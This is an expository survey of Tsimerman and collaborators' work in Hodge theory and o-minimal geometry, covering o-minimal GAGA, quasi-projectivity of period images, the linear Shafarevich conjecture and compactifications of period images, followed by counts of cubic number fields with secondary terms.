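The new theory starts with definable analytic spaces, which are defined relative to a fixed o-minimal structure and made of finitely many charts. Each chart is the set of common zeros of finitely many definable holomorphic functions on a definable open subset of Cⁿ, and the changes of coordinates between charts are definable and holomorphic. The equations are part of the data, so z = 0 and z² = 0 define different spaces. Both consist of one point, but the functions on the second are the expressions a + bz with z² = 0, which record a value and a first derivative. A thickening of a space adds such infinitesimal information to it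 without adding points.

Covers of definable analytic spaces must be finite. The function e^z is definable in R_an,exp on every bounded disc, and infinitely many such discs cover the plane. If infinite covers were allowed, these pieces would glue to make e^z a definable function on the whole plane. With finite covers, the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem, applied to graphs, shows that the only definable holomorphic functions on the plane are polynomials. Other holomorphic functions can still be definable on smaller domains, as e^z is on the strip 0 < Im z < 1.

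A definable coherent sheaf has finitely many generators and relations on each set of some finite definable cover, and the coefficients of the relations are definable holomorphic functions. For this definition to work well, the relations between finitely many definable holomorphic functions must have finitely many generators locally. Kiyoshi Oka proved the corresponding theorem for ordinary holomorphic functions. Bakker and colleagues follow the classical proof and check that finite definable covers suffice at every step. They use a definable version of division by a polynomial and Peterzil and Starchenko's definable version of projection to a lower-dimensional space.

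### The o-minimal GAGA theorem

The theorem applies to algebraic varieties and also to algebraic spaces, which Michael Artin introduced. An algebraic space is a quotient of a variety by an equivalence relation that is algebraic and locally identifies pieces of the variety isomorphically. All algebraic spaces here are separated and of finite type over the complex numbers. Let X be such a space and X^def the corresponding definable analytic space. A coherent sheaf F on X gives a definable coherent sheaf F^def on X^def. The theorem states that

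the functor F ↦ F^def is fully faithful and exact, and its essential image is closed under subobjects and quotients.

X need not be compact. Fully faithful means that the definable maps from F^def to G^def are exactly the algebraic maps from F to G. For example, non-isomorphic line bundles on the elliptic curve without its point at infinity remain non-isomorphic as definable line bundles. Exactness means that the functor preserves kernels and quotients. The last part is that every definable coherent subsheaf or quotient of an algebraic coherent sheaf is algebraic.

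Unlike Serre's theorem, this one does not make every definable coherent sheaf algebraic. (Simpson writes that the functor is not fully faithful, but the property that fails is essential surjectivity.) Bakker and colleagues give a family of counterexamples on the complex plane without the origin. In one, the sections are the multivalued holomorphic functions whose values are multiplied by e^(−2π) after one anticlockwise loop around the origin. These functions have single-valued branches on each sector, and the branches differ by constant factors on overlaps. Since finitely many sectors cover the space, the functions form a definable line bundle.

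Every algebraic line bundle on this space is trivial. If the definable line bundle were algebraic, it would have a definable section with no zeros. The obvious candidate is q^i = e^(i log q). For positive q it equals

cos(log q) + i sin(log q),

which is real exactly when q = e^(πk) for an integer k. This set is infinite and contains no interval, so q^i is not definable. Any other section without zeros has the form qⁿ e^(g(q)) q^i, where g is holomorphic away from the origin, and definability would force g to be a polynomial in q and 1/q. For positive q the argument of the section is then log q + Im g(q), which is unbounded and takes values in πZ infinitely often. So no section works in any o-minimal structure. With a real exponent α in place of i, the function q^α is definable on sectors in R_an,exp, and the line bundle is trivial.

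To prove the theorem, it is enough to show that a definable coherent subsheaf E of an algebraic coherent sheaf F is algebraic. This implies the statement about maps, since the graph of a map from F to G is a subsheaf of F ⊕ G. It also implies the statement about quotients, since the kernel determines the quotient.

Suppose F is a vector bundle on an ordinary variety X and E is a subbundle of rank r. Then E gives an r-dimensional subspace of each fibre of F, and so determines a definable analytic map from X to an algebraic bundle of Grassmannians. The graph of this map is closed, so the map is algebraic by the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem.

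In general, the same theorem shows that E is a subbundle outside a smaller closed algebraic subset Z, and hence algebraic there. Let Ẽ be the largest subsheaf of F that agrees with E outside Z. It is algebraic and contains E. By a definable version of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, there is a number n such that multiplying a section of Ẽ by any n functions that vanish on Z gives a section of E. E is therefore determined by its image in the quotient of Ẽ by all such products. This quotient is a sheaf on a thickening of Z. A separate reduction shows that the theorem for Z implies the theorem for its thickenings. Since Z has smaller dimension than X, induction on dimension completes the proof.

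### Images of algebraic varieties

The Peterzil–Starchenko theorem concerns subsets of algebraic varieties. Bakker and colleagues prove a counterpart for images of varieties, which are the subject of Griffiths' conjecture. If X is an algebraic space, S is a definable analytic space and φ: X^def → S is a proper definable analytic map, then the image of φ is an algebraic space and φ is an algebraic map onto it. The algebraic structure on the image is unique.

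The theorem of Cattani, Deligne and Kaplan on Hodge loci had already suggested such a result for period maps. It implies that the pairs of points of X with the same image in Γ\D form an algebraic subset of X × X, and one could try to construct the image from X by identifying these pairs. Algebraicity of the set of pairs is not enough in general. Bakker and colleagues give an example of a non-algebraic proper analytic map from an algebraic variety onto an analytic space for which this set is algebraic, even with its natural equations. This cannot happen if the map is definable.

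The proof is by induction on the dimension of X. The main case is when X is smooth and the image S is irreducible. Over a dense open subset U of S, the fibres of φ are smooth compact subvarieties of X. The Hilbert space of X is an algebraic space that parametrises all the compact algebraic subspaces of X. Sending each point of U to its fibre embeds U in the Hilbert space, because different fibres are disjoint. By definability, the image is algebraic. Taking its closure and normalising gives an algebraic space B with a proper map to S that is an isomorphism over U.

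The rest of S is a closed subset Z of smaller dimension, which is algebraic by induction. But Z and its complement do not determine S. For example, the map t ↦ (t², t³) sends the complex line bijectively onto the curve y² = x³ and is an isomorphism away from t = 0, so the line and the curve both consist of a punctured line and one more point. But the polynomial functions on the curve are the polynomials in t with no linear term, so they are constant to first order at t = 0, while functions on the line have the form a + bt to first order.

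Bakker and colleagues therefore consider the thickenings of Z in S of every order, together with those of its preimage in B. Artin's 1970 theorem constructs an algebraic map B → S from a compatible system of algebraic maps between the thickenings. They build this system one order at a time. The additional functions on each thickening of Z form a definable coherent subsheaf of a sheaf already known to be algebraic, so they are algebraic by o-minimal GAGA. The theory must therefore include thickenings, even though the conjecture is about ordinary varieties. Artin's theorem also explains the use of algebraic spaces, since the image of a variety under a proper map may be an algebraic space that is not a variety.

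The target Γ\D of a period map is a definable analytic space, and Bakker, Klingler and Tsimerman had proved that the map is definable in R_an,exp. The theorem applies once the base is enlarged to make the map proper. The closure of the image is therefore an algebraic space Y, and the map from the original base to Y is algebraic.

On a thickened base, the definability of a period map is an extra assumption. Let C be a smooth affine modular curve, and thicken it by adding a variable ε with ε² = 0. A vector field v and a holomorphic function f on C define a map from the thickening to C that pulls back a function s to s + εf·v(s). This map is the identity on ordinary points. If f is not algebraic, for example the exponential of a nonconstant algebraic function, the map is not algebraic. Period maps that come from smooth projective families are definable even on thickened bases, because their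 Hodge filtrations are algebraic.

### Ampleness on the image

To show that Y is quasi-projective, it remains to prove that L is ample on Y. Positive curvature does not imply this directly, because Y may be singular and need not be compact. Bakker and colleagues first use the Hodge filtration and o-minimal GAGA to show that some power of L is an algebraic line bundle on Y, which is enough. They then take a smooth variety X with a proper map to Y that is an isomorphism outside a smaller subset, and compactify X by adding hypersurfaces, as in the proof that period maps are definable.

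After passing to a finite cover, they may assume that the monodromy around these hypersurfaces is unipotent, so L extends to the compactification. By Schmid's estimates, the metric on L degenerates slowly enough near the boundary that integrals of the curvature over X compute intersection numbers on the compactification, just as the integral over the fundamental domain gave 1/12. L therefore has non-negative degree on every curve, and its top self-intersection number is positive because the period map is an immersion at a typical point of X. It follows that the number of independent sections of L^m grows like m^d, where d is the dimension of X.

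A section on X need not come from a section on Y. If X → Y collapses a curve to a point, the pullback of L is trivial on that curve, and a section from Y must be constant along it. In general, X has a subspace T, lying over the points where X → Y is not an isomorphism, such that a section on X comes from Y exactly when its restriction to T comes from the image of T.

Bakker and colleagues choose a hypersurface in X that contains T. Its image in Y has smaller dimension, so by induction L has enough sections there. Using a vanishing theorem of Takao Fujita, they then extend sections of high powers of L from the hypersurface to the compactification of X. The extended sections come from Y because their restrictions to T do. They separate the points of Y, so they give the required embedding in projective space. One can choose them all to vanish on the boundary, as g₂³ − 27g₃² does at infinity.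 The estimates for L draw on Brunebarbe's earlier work on Higgs bundles. In the journal version, part of the argument became a general criterion for quasi-projectivity.

### Moduli spaces

Simpson recalls that Griffiths hoped to use period images to construct moduli spaces. This requires the Hodge structure to distinguish the varieties, at least locally. A class of varieties satisfies the infinitesimal Torelli theorem if every first-order deformation of a variety in the class changes its Hodge structure to first order. When this holds, the points of the moduli space M with a given Hodge structure are isolated. They also form an algebraic set, so there are finitely many of them. The map from M to its period image Y therefore has finite fibres. Since L is ample on Y, its pullback to M is ample, so M is quasi-projective. The argument applies to smooth polarised varieties whose moduli problem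 is separated and which have finite automorphism groups.

Eckart Viehweg had proved similar results for varieties whose canonical bundle satisfies a positivity condition. The new argument doesn't require this condition, so it also covers many Fano varieties, whose canonical bundle is negative. Bakker and colleagues apply it to smooth complete intersections, which are varieties of codimension c in projective space defined by c equations. They prove that their moduli space is quasi-projective in every positive dimension and for all degrees of at least 2, except in the case of a single quadric.

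Olivier Benoist had previously proved this when all the degrees are equal, or when all except the smallest are equal. Neither his results nor Viehweg's cover intersections of two quadrics and a cubic in seven-dimensional projective space, which are Fano fourfolds. Hubert Flenner proved the infinitesimal Torelli theorem in this setting, but it fails for cubic surfaces and for even-dimensional intersections of two quadrics. For a cubic surface, all of H² has type (1,1), so the Hodge structure never changes. The moduli spaces in these two cases were already known to be quasi-projective.

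If M has a period map with finite fibres, every analytic map from an algebraic variety to M is algebraic, which generalises Borel's theorem for Shimura varieties. The complex plane without 0 and 1, the base of the Legendre family, is such an M. An entire function that never takes the value 0 or 1 is an analytic map from the complex plane to this M, so it must be a polynomial. A nonconstant polynomial takes every value, so the function is constant, which is Picard's theorem. Omitting one value is not enough, since the exponential function is nonconstant and omits only 0.

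Varieties that are singular or not compact have mixed Hodge structures, which are built from ordinary Hodge structures of several weights. Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman extended the theorem to these structures in *Quasiprojectivity of images of mixed period maps* (2020). They proved that the closure of the image of any admissible mixed period map is quasi-projective, where admissibility is a condition on the behaviour near the boundary. In the proof, they study the map from this image to the period image of the ordinary Hodge structures that make up the mixed ones.

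## Universal covers and compactified period images

The period images in the theorem come from variations of Hodge structure, and they are algebraic but usually not compact. Tsimerman and his co-authors have extended the theorem in two ways. In 2024 they replaced the variation of Hodge structure with an arbitrary linear representation of the fundamental group, which led to a proof of one case of a conjecture by Igor Shafarevich. In 2025 they constructed compactifications of the images.

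### Universal covers and holomorphic convexity

The curve y² = x⁵ + 1, together with its point at infinity, has genus 2, so it is a surface with two handles. Cutting it along four suitable loops through one point leaves an octagon. Copies of this octagon tile the hyperbolic plane, and the curve is the quotient of the plane by the group that permutes the tiles. The hyperbolic plane is the curve's universal cover, the simply connected space that covers it. The group is the curve's fundamental group, which consists of loops on the curve up to deformation.

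The universal cover of a smooth projective complex curve is the projective line in genus 0, the complex plane C in genus 1, and the upper half-plane H, a model of the hyperbolic plane, in genus 2 or more. No such list exists in higher dimensions. In his textbook *Basic Algebraic Geometry*, Shafarevich asked whether the universal cover of a smooth projective variety is always holomorphically convex. A complex manifold is holomorphically convex if, for every sequence of points without an accumulation point, some holomorphic function on the manifold is unbounded on the sequence.

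The half-plane has this property. It is equivalent to the unit disc, where every sequence without an accumulation point has a subsequence that tends to a boundary point ζ, and the function 1/(z − ζ) is unbounded on that subsequence. Compact spaces have the property trivially, because every sequence in them has an accumulation point. The space C² without the origin lacks the property, because every holomorphic function on it extends to the origin, by a theorem of Hartogs, and is therefore bounded on the sequence (1/n, 0).

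Stein spaces are the holomorphically convex spaces on which holomorphic functions separate points. A space is holomorphically convex exactly when it has a proper holomorphic map to a Stein space. For example, if C is a curve of genus 2, the universal cover of C × P¹ is H × P¹, where H is the upper half-plane. This cover is holomorphically convex because its projection to H, which is Stein, is proper. It is not Stein, because holomorphic functions cannot separate points on a copy of P¹.

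Suppose several curves in a projective variety X form a closed chain, each meeting the next. If the loops on each single curve give only finitely many elements of the fundamental group of X, but a loop around the whole chain has infinite order, then the conjecture is false. This is because the chain unrolls in the universal cover into an infinite string of compact curves. Every holomorphic function is constant on each compact curve, and hence on the whole string, so it is bounded on a sequence of points that moves along the string forever.

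### The theorem for linear fundamental groups

A linear representation of the fundamental group assigns an invertible matrix to each loop, so that composing loops multiplies their matrices. It is almost faithful if it sends only finitely many elements of the group to the identity matrix. Ludmil Katzarkov proved Shafarevich's conjecture for nilpotent fundamental groups and, with Mohan Ramachandran, for surfaces whose fundamental group has a faithful representation with Zariski-dense image in a reductive group. In 2004 Philippe Eyssidieux extended the second result to all dimensions. Eyssidieux, Katzarkov, Tony Pantev and Ramachandran removed the reductivity condition in *Linear Shafarevich Conjecture* (2009), which proves the conjecture for every smooth projective variety whose fundamental group has an almost faithful complex representation.

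In *The linear Shafarevich conjecture for quasiprojective varieties and algebraicity of Shafarevich morphisms*, Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman (2024) prove the corresponding result for varieties that need not be compact. Let X be a connected normal algebraic variety whose fundamental group has an almost faithful complex representation. Then X is an open part of a space X̄ whose universal cover is holomorphically convex and whose fundamental group differs from that of X only by a finite kernel. The universal cover of X is therefore a holomorphically convex space with a closed analytic subset removed. The enlargement is sometimes necessary. For example, C² without the origin is simply connected but not holomorphically convex. X̄ may have orbifold points, but some finite cover of it has none.

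Under the weaker hypothesis that the fundamental group of X has a complex representation with infinite image, the universal cover of X still has a nonconstant holomorphic function.

Their other main theorem gives, for any set Σ of representations of bounded dimension, a unique algebraic map from X that contracts exactly the subvarieties on which the representations in Σ have uniformly finite image. This map is the Shafarevich morphism of Σ. For X = C × P¹ and a faithful representation, it is the projection to C. If Σ consists of the monodromy of a single variation of Hodge structure, the period map is this morphism followed by a finite map. The theorem extends the algebraicity part of Griffiths' conjecture to representations that do not come from variations of Hodge structure.

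For projective varieties, Frédéric Campana and János Kollár had constructed a version of this map that may be undefined on a smaller subset. For semisimple representations on quasi-projective varieties, Brunebarbe constructed an analytic map, as did Deng, Yamanoi and Katzarkov in *Reductive Shafarevich Conjecture* (2023). *Reductive Shafarevich Conjecture* also shows that the map becomes algebraic after a modification of the spaces.

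Bakker and colleagues point out that, for some one-dimensional representations on abelian varieties, not every cover on which the representation becomes trivial is holomorphically convex. For example, let A = C²/Λ be an abelian surface that contains no elliptic curve, and consider the representation that sends three generators of Λ to 1 and the fourth to 2. It becomes trivial on the cover C²/Λ′, where Λ′ is the group generated by the first three, but this cover is not holomorphically convex.

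The real span V of Λ′ has dimension three and contains a complex line W. Any holomorphic function on the cover is bounded on the compact set V/Λ′, so by Liouville's theorem it is constant along W. The image of W is dense in V/Λ′, since otherwise A would contain an elliptic curve. The function is therefore constant on V/Λ′, and so everywhere. The cover is not compact but has only constant holomorphic functions, so it is not holomorphically convex.

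For this reason the general theorem on covers assumes that Σ is an absolute Hodge set. Such sets are algebraic and compatible with Hodge theory in a strong sense. The set of all representations of a given dimension is one example, and it is enough for the theorem on universal covers.

### Period maps without a lattice

*Non-abelian Hodge theory for non-proper varieties and the linear Shafarevich conjecture* (Bakker, 2026), a survey for the 2026 congress, sketches the proofs. It begins with a variation of Hodge structure whose period map is proper, with image Y in Γ\D. The preimage of Y in the period domain D is a cover of Y. To prove that this cover is Stein, Bakker uses a function on D that, on the cover, is strictly plurisubharmonic (the complex analogue of strictly convex) and tends to infinity towards the edge. On the unit disc, −log(1 − |z|²) is such a function.

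An arbitrary representation has no Hodge structure, so the first step is to enlarge Σ to the smallest closed absolute Hodge set that contains it. This does not change the Shafarevich morphism. By the non-abelian Hodge theory of Simpson and Takuro Mochizuki, every component of the larger set contains representations that come from complex variations of Hodge structure, which have period maps.

Complex variations lack the integer lattice that made Γ discrete. Matrices with entries in Z[√2], for instance, can come arbitrarily close to the identity. They form a discrete group only when paired with their conjugates, in which −√2 replaces √2. Entries with denominators cause a different problem. For each prime p in the denominators, harmonic maps to a p-adic counterpart of a symmetric space lead to an algebraic map on X. This map contracts exactly the subvarieties on which a change of basis removes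 the powers of p from the denominators.

Combining the period maps with these algebraic maps gives a map

φ: X̃ → D × M,

where X̃ is the cover of X on which the representations in Σ become trivial, D is now a product of period domains and M is an algebraic variety. After X has been enlarged if necessary, the connected components of the fibres of φ are compact. Contracting each component to a point gives a new analytic space, and dividing by the group of the cover gives an analytic map from X to a space Y.

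The proof that Y is algebraic uses o-minimality. The earlier proof for period maps used the quotient Γ\D as a definable target, but here the action of the group on D × M may be so far from discrete that no reasonable quotient exists. Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman instead divide X into finitely many definable pieces that lift to X̃. The map φ is definable on each lifted piece, and they prove that contracting the connected components of its fibres gives a definable map too. This contraction, called Stein factorization, is classical for algebraic and analytic maps, but the classical proofs use cohomology, which behaves badly here because definable covers must be finite. The contracted pieces glue to give Y a definable structure, and o-minimal GAGA then implies that Y is algebraic.

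The argument also gives a new proof that ordinary period maps are algebraic, up to a finite map. It needs only Schmid's nilpotent orbit theorem, not the harder result that finitely many Siegel sets contain the lifted period map.

To prove holomorphic convexity, they first treat semisimple representations whose monodromy around the boundary of X has only roots of unity as eigenvalues. The function they use is the sum of squared distances from a base point, measured in a symmetric space and its p-adic counterparts. They use the Ax–Schanuel theorem for abelian varieties to prove that this function is strictly plurisubharmonic on a dense open set. They then use mixed period maps to treat the remaining representations.

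This works because the representations with such boundary monodromy are Zariski-dense in every absolute Hodge set. The proof of this density also uses transcendence theory. For example, the equation f′ = af/z has monodromy e^(2πia). If a and e^(2πia) are both algebraic, the Gelfond–Schneider theorem implies that a is rational, so the monodromy is a root of unity.

### Fundamental groups that are not linear

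Shafarevich's question remains open for general projective varieties. Domingo Toledo constructed smooth projective varieties whose fundamental groups are not residually finite, meaning that some nontrivial element becomes trivial in every finite quotient. Finitely generated groups of matrices are residually finite, so Toledo's groups have no faithful linear representation, and it is not obvious how to apply Hodge theory. Simpson noted in October 2026 that one can still construct a Shafarevich morphism in general, but that nothing is known about the universal cover of its target.

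If the fundamental group is infinite, the universal cover is not compact, so the conjecture implies that the cover has a nonconstant holomorphic function. Even the existence of one such function is unclear. Bogomolov and De Oliveira, in *Convexity of coverings of projective varieties and vanishing theorems*, examine what would follow if there were none, and propose a weaker form of the conjecture. *H_1-semistability for projective groups* (2014) concerns a group-theoretic version, which is whether the fundamental group of every smooth projective variety is also the fundamental group of one whose universal cover is holomorphically convex. A positive answer would not settle the original conjecture, since different varieties can have the same fundamental group.

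Some groups have faithful representations over fields of characteristic p but not over the complex numbers. *Linear Shafarevich Conjecture in positive characteristic, Hyperbolicity and Applications* (2024) uses such representations to prove cases of the conjecture for complex projective surfaces. Aguilar and Garay's *A Real Shafarevich Conjecture for Universal Covers* (March 2026) proposes a refinement for varieties defined over the real numbers, in which the universal cover should satisfy a convexity condition that takes the real points into account.

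### The classical Baily–Borel compactification

The modular curve SL₂(Z)\H is the complex line with coordinate j, and adding the point j = ∞ makes it a projective line. This corresponds to adding ∞ and all the rational numbers to the half-plane H. The substitutions in SL₂(Z) move ∞ to every fraction a/c in lowest terms, so all these points become a single point of the quotient. The coordinate q = e^(2πiτ) extends to a neighbourhood of this point and vanishes there.

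Modular forms give the same compactification. Every modular form that stays bounded as the imaginary part of τ tends to infinity is a polynomial in g₂ and g₃. The compactified curve consists of the pairs (g₂, g₃) other than (0, 0), up to the rescaling that replaces them by (λ⁻⁴g₂, λ⁻⁶g₃). Pairs with g₂³ ≠ 27g₃² give elliptic curves. All the others are equivalent to (3, 1), which gives the cubic

y² = 4x³ − 3x − 1 = (x − 1)(2x + 1)².

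This curve crosses itself at x = −1/2. The added point therefore represents a degenerate elliptic curve.

Ichirō Satake constructed a similar compactification of A_g in 1956. It adds A_{g−1}, A_{g−2} and so on down to the single point A₀, so the three-dimensional A₂ gains a curve and a point. Walter Baily proved that it is projective, and he and Armand Borel extended the construction to all Shimura varieties in 1966.

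The boundary of the Baily–Borel compactification records only part of a degeneration. When an abelian surface degenerates in the mildest way, the limit is given by an elliptic curve E and a point on E that describes how E is joined to a copy of C^×. The boundary records E but not the point.

### Compactifying period images

Griffiths realised in 1970 that he could not expect to compactify the whole of Γ\D, so he suggested compactifying period images instead, using sections of the Griffiths line bundle L. Bakker, Stefano Filipazzi, Mirko Mauri and Tsimerman carried this out in *Baily–Borel compactifications of period images and the b-semiampleness conjecture* (2025). Quanta Magazine describes a theorem in Hodge theory by Tsimerman, Bakker and two collaborators, which it dates to 2024. That description fits this paper except for the date, since the paper first appeared in August 2025. The 2024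 paper on universal covers has three authors, not four.

Let Y be a period image, meaning the closure of the image of a period map. They prove that Y has a projective compactification Y^BB with the following properties:

1. Suppose Z is smooth, D_Z is a union of hypersurfaces in Z that cross like coordinate hyperplanes, and an algebraic map from Z − D_Z to Y is the period map of a variation of Hodge structure. Then the map extends to all of Z, with values in Y^BB.
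2. Some power of L extends to an ample line bundle on Y^BB.
3. The sections of powers of L that grow moderately at the boundary form a finitely generated ring, and this ring determines Y^BB, as the ring of modular forms determines the compactified modular curve.

The theorem applies, for example, to the 101-dimensional period image of the smooth quintic threefolds. It also generalizes Borel's theorem on analytic maps. In this version, a map to Y from a product of punctured discs extends over the punctures if it lifts locally to the period domain.

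The main difficulty is showing that L is semiample on a compactification X of the original base, once the monodromy around the boundary is unipotent. A line bundle is semiample if some power of it has sections with no common zero. These sections define a map to projective space that contracts exactly the curves on which the bundle has degree zero. Schmid's theory shows that L has non-negative degree on every curve, but a line bundle with this property need not be semiample.

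To see why, glue the points 0 and ∞ of a projective line to form a curve with a node. Gluing the fibres of the trivial line bundle over these points with a factor c gives a line bundle of degree zero on the nodal curve. A section of its m-th power is a constant s with s = cᵐs, so it vanishes unless cᵐ = 1. The bundle is therefore semiample exactly when c is a root of unity. The boundary of X can contain closed chains of curves on which L has degree zero, and L can be semiample only if the factor picked up around each chain is a root of unity. Mark Green, Griffiths and Robles had proved that these factors are roots of unity.

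Bakker and colleagues build the compactification one stratum at a time, starting with the largest. Each stratum is itself a period image and therefore algebraic. The construction needs two kinds of sections, because algebraic sections separate the points of a stratum but may not extend to a neighbourhood of it, while sections built from limits of Hodge structures do extend but may not separate points away from the stratum. Near each new stratum, they use both kinds to embed the enlarged space in projective space by a definable analytic map. O-minimal GAGA then makes the enlarged space algebraic, which supplies the algebraic sections for the next step.

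### The canonical bundle formula

The same argument settles a conjecture about the classification of algebraic varieties. The minimal model program classifies varieties by their canonical class K, the divisor class of a differential form of top degree. Often K is trivial on the fibres of a map Y → X, and geometers want to reduce questions about Y to questions about the smaller variety X.

Kunihiko Kodaira made this reduction in the 1960s for a surface S with a map f to a curve C whose typical fibres are elliptic curves. For a minimal surface of this kind,

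K_S = f*(K_C + B_C + M_C),

where B_C depends on the singular fibres and M_C, the moduli part, on how the smooth fibres vary. The degree of M_C is one twelfth of the degree of the map from C to the compactified j-line. Take a K3 surface with 24 nodal fibres over C = P¹. The function j has 24 simple poles, so M_C has degree 2. Nodal fibres contribute nothing to B_C, and K_C has degree −2. The total is zero, as it should be, because K3 surfaces have trivial canonical class.

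In this case 12M_C is the pullback of a point on a projective line, so M_C is semiample. When X has higher dimension, j may be undefined at some points. In the family y² = 4x³ − g₂x − g₃ over the plane with coordinates g₂ and g₃, j takes every value arbitrarily close to the origin. Repeatedly blowing up the origin turns j into a well-defined map. The moduli part is called b-semiample (the "b" stands for birational) if it becomes semiample after X is modified in this way.

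Yuri Prokhorov and Vyacheslav Shokurov conjectured in 2009 that this always happens when the canonical class, possibly after adding a boundary divisor with mild singularities, is trivial on the fibres. If the moduli part is b-semiample, a multiple mM has many sections on a suitable model, and one can replace M by 1/m times the zero set of a typical section. This puts an actual divisor in place of a divisor class, so the right-hand side of the formula describes an ordinary variety with a boundary divisor, to which the usual theorems of the program apply in lower dimension.

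Prokhorov and Shokurov proved the conjecture for fibres of dimension one, and later work settled dimension two. Osamu Fujino had treated fibres that are abelian varieties or K3 surfaces, whose moduli spaces are Shimura varieties with a Baily–Borel compactification. Bakker and colleagues proved the conjecture in every dimension, assuming that the boundary divisor is effective over a typical point of X.

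They pass to a suitable cover of X, where the moduli part comes from a line bundle whose fibres are the deepest pieces of Hodge structures. For a family of smooth Calabi–Yau varieties, this is the line of top-degree holomorphic forms. They show that such a Hodge bundle is semiample under two conditions, and give examples showing that neither can be dropped. One condition concerns subvarieties on which the bundle has too few sections, and the other is the condition on closed chains of curves. For the moduli part, the factor picked up around a chain comes from a birational symmetry of a fibre acting on differential forms, and such symmetries act through a finite group. On elliptic curves, for example, they multiply dx/y by a root of unity of order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the twelfth power of the factor is always 1.

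The result also gives a compactification of the moduli space of smooth polarised Calabi–Yau varieties, normalised if necessary, on which a power of the Hodge bundle extends to an ample bundle. This compactification is in general smaller than Y^BB, which maps onto it.

### A second proof in 2026

In *Semiampleness of Hodge line bundles and b-semiampleness of the moduli part* (November 2026), Hu, Liu and Shen prove the semiampleness theorems without o-minimality. They follow the earlier paper's overall strategy but replace its definable step. They show that a power of the line bundle is trivial on a neighbourhood of every connected chain of degree-zero curves, then extend sections by induction on dimension, using classical vanishing theorems. They disclose that AI tools helped them explore arguments and check calculations.

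One application in their paper concerns varieties of log Calabi–Yau type, whose canonical class becomes trivial after adding a suitable boundary divisor. If such a variety maps with connected fibres onto another normal projective variety, the target is also of log Calabi–Yau type. They give an example showing that the same is not true of weak Fano varieties.

For elliptic surfaces the multiple 12M_C always works, and mathematicians would like a similar uniform multiple in higher dimensions. Hu and colleagues obtain one that depends only on the dimension of the fibres and the coefficients of the boundary. However, they assume that the boundary is big on the fibres and has only mild singularities there, which excludes families of Calabi–Yau varieties without a boundary.

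The geometric meaning of the new boundary points is also only partly understood. Shokurov predicted that two degenerations should give the same point exactly when certain smallest strata of the degenerate varieties are birationally equivalent in a way that respects their canonical classes. Bakker and colleagues consider this plausible for their compactification of Calabi–Yau moduli, but only up to a finite ambiguity, and they do not prove it.

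## Counting number fields and bounding class groups

Tsimerman's second main line of research concerns how many number fields there are and how large certain parts of their class groups can be. The International Mathematical Union's short citation does not mention this work. One of the papers, on fields of degree four, was among the "high-return" projects he chose in the years before the medal. According to Quanta Magazine, he had long wanted to finish it but had been avoiding its dense technical details. He and Arul Shankar then spent several months on the calculations.

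### Fields ordered by discriminant

Adjoining a root of an irreducible polynomial of degree n to the rational numbers gives a number field of degree n. The algebraic integers in the field form a lattice in n-dimensional space. The field's discriminant is, up to sign and a power of 4, the square of the volume of the lattice's basic cell. Adjoining √5 gives a field of discriminant 5, and adjoining i gives one of discriminant −4. The cubic field with the smallest discriminant in absolute value is generated by a root of x³ − x − 1 and has discriminant −23.

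Charles Hermite proved that only finitely many number fields have discriminant below a given bound. *Four Perspectives on Secondary Terms in the Davenport-Heilbronn Theorems* (Thorne, 2012) outlines the proof. A theorem of Hermann Minkowski gives a generator of the field whose conjugates are all small. The generator's minimal polynomial therefore has small whole-number coefficients, and only finitely many such polynomials exist. The number of fields of degree n whose discriminant has absolute value below X is therefore finite, and is written N_n(X).

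Mathematicians expect N_n(X) to grow in proportion to X for every n ≥ 2. For quadratic fields, an elementary argument gives (6/π²)X. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found the constant for cubic fields in 1971, and Manjul Bhargava later found it for degrees 4 and 5, using earlier work on some of the quartic fields. For higher degrees, Bhargava conjectured the constant for fields with the largest possible Galois group. In *Heuristics for the asymptotics of the number of Sn-number fields* (2020), Shankar and Tsimerman support his conjecture with a heuristic argument that counts elements of small height in such fields. They make the argument rigorous in degree 3, which gives a new elementary proof of Davenport and Heilbronn's result.

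According to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem, about X/(12ζ(3)) ≈ 0.0693X cubic fields have discriminant between 0 and X, where ζ is the Riemann zeta function, and three times as many have discriminant between −X and 0. The first large tables did not fit the theorem well. Belabas, Bhargava and Pomerance recount that Llorente and Quer found fewer than 86% of the predicted number of fields with positive discriminant up to 10⁷.

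In *Density of cubic field discriminants*, Roberts conjectured that the formula has a second, negative term of order X^(5/6). He tested it on counts by Karim Belabas that reach 10¹¹. The table below gives some of the counts for negative discriminants, with the prediction errors rounded to three figures.

| X | Cubic fields with discriminant between −X and 0 | Main term minus count | Both terms minus count |
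|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1,520 | 560 | 9 |
| 10⁶ | 182,417 | 25,600 | −20 |
| 10⁸ | 19,609,185 | 1,190,000 | 1,190 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2,024,660,098 | 55,100,000 | −1,760 |

Even at X = 10¹⁰, the main term is nearly 3% too large, because X^(5/6) is smaller than X only by a factor of X^(1/6), or about 46.

Bhargava, Shankar and Tsimerman (2010), in *On the Davenport-Heilbronn theorems and second order terms*, proved the conjecture. For positive discriminants the formula is

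N₃(0, X) = X/(12ζ(3)) + cX^(5/6) + smaller terms, with c = 4ζ(1/3)/(5Γ(2/3)³ζ(5/3)) ≈ −0.148,

where Γ is the gamma function. For negative discriminants the main term is three times as large and the second term √3 times as large. Taniguchi and Thorne (2011), in *Secondary terms in counting functions for cubic fields*, proved the same formula independently.

### Slicing the cusp

Bhargava, Shankar and Tsimerman count cubic fields by counting integer points in a four-dimensional region. Choose a basis 1, ω, θ of the field's ring of integers, adjusted so that ωθ is a whole number. The multiplication table of ω and θ then contains four whole numbers a, b, c, d, which are the coefficients of a binary cubic form

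ax³ + bx²y + cxy² + dy³.

The form and the ring have the same discriminant. For the field of discriminant −23, one such form is x³ − xy² − y³. Changing the ring's basis transforms the form by a matrix in GL₂(Z), the group of 2 × 2 whole-number matrices with determinant ±1. As with the parameter τ of an elliptic curve, a fundamental domain contains essentially one representative of each class. It remains to count the integer points (a, b, c, d) in this domain whose discriminant is below X in absolute value. The part of the domain with discriminant between 0 and X has volume (π²/72)X.

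Some irreducible forms give only a smaller ring inside a field's full ring of integers. For each prime p, a condition on the coefficients modulo p² determines whether the ring is as large as possible at p, and a proportion (1 − p⁻²)(1 − p⁻³) of forms satisfies it. The product of these proportions over all primes is 1/(ζ(2)ζ(3)). Since ζ(2) = π²/6, multiplying the volume by this product gives X/(12ζ(3)), the Davenport–Heilbronn main term.

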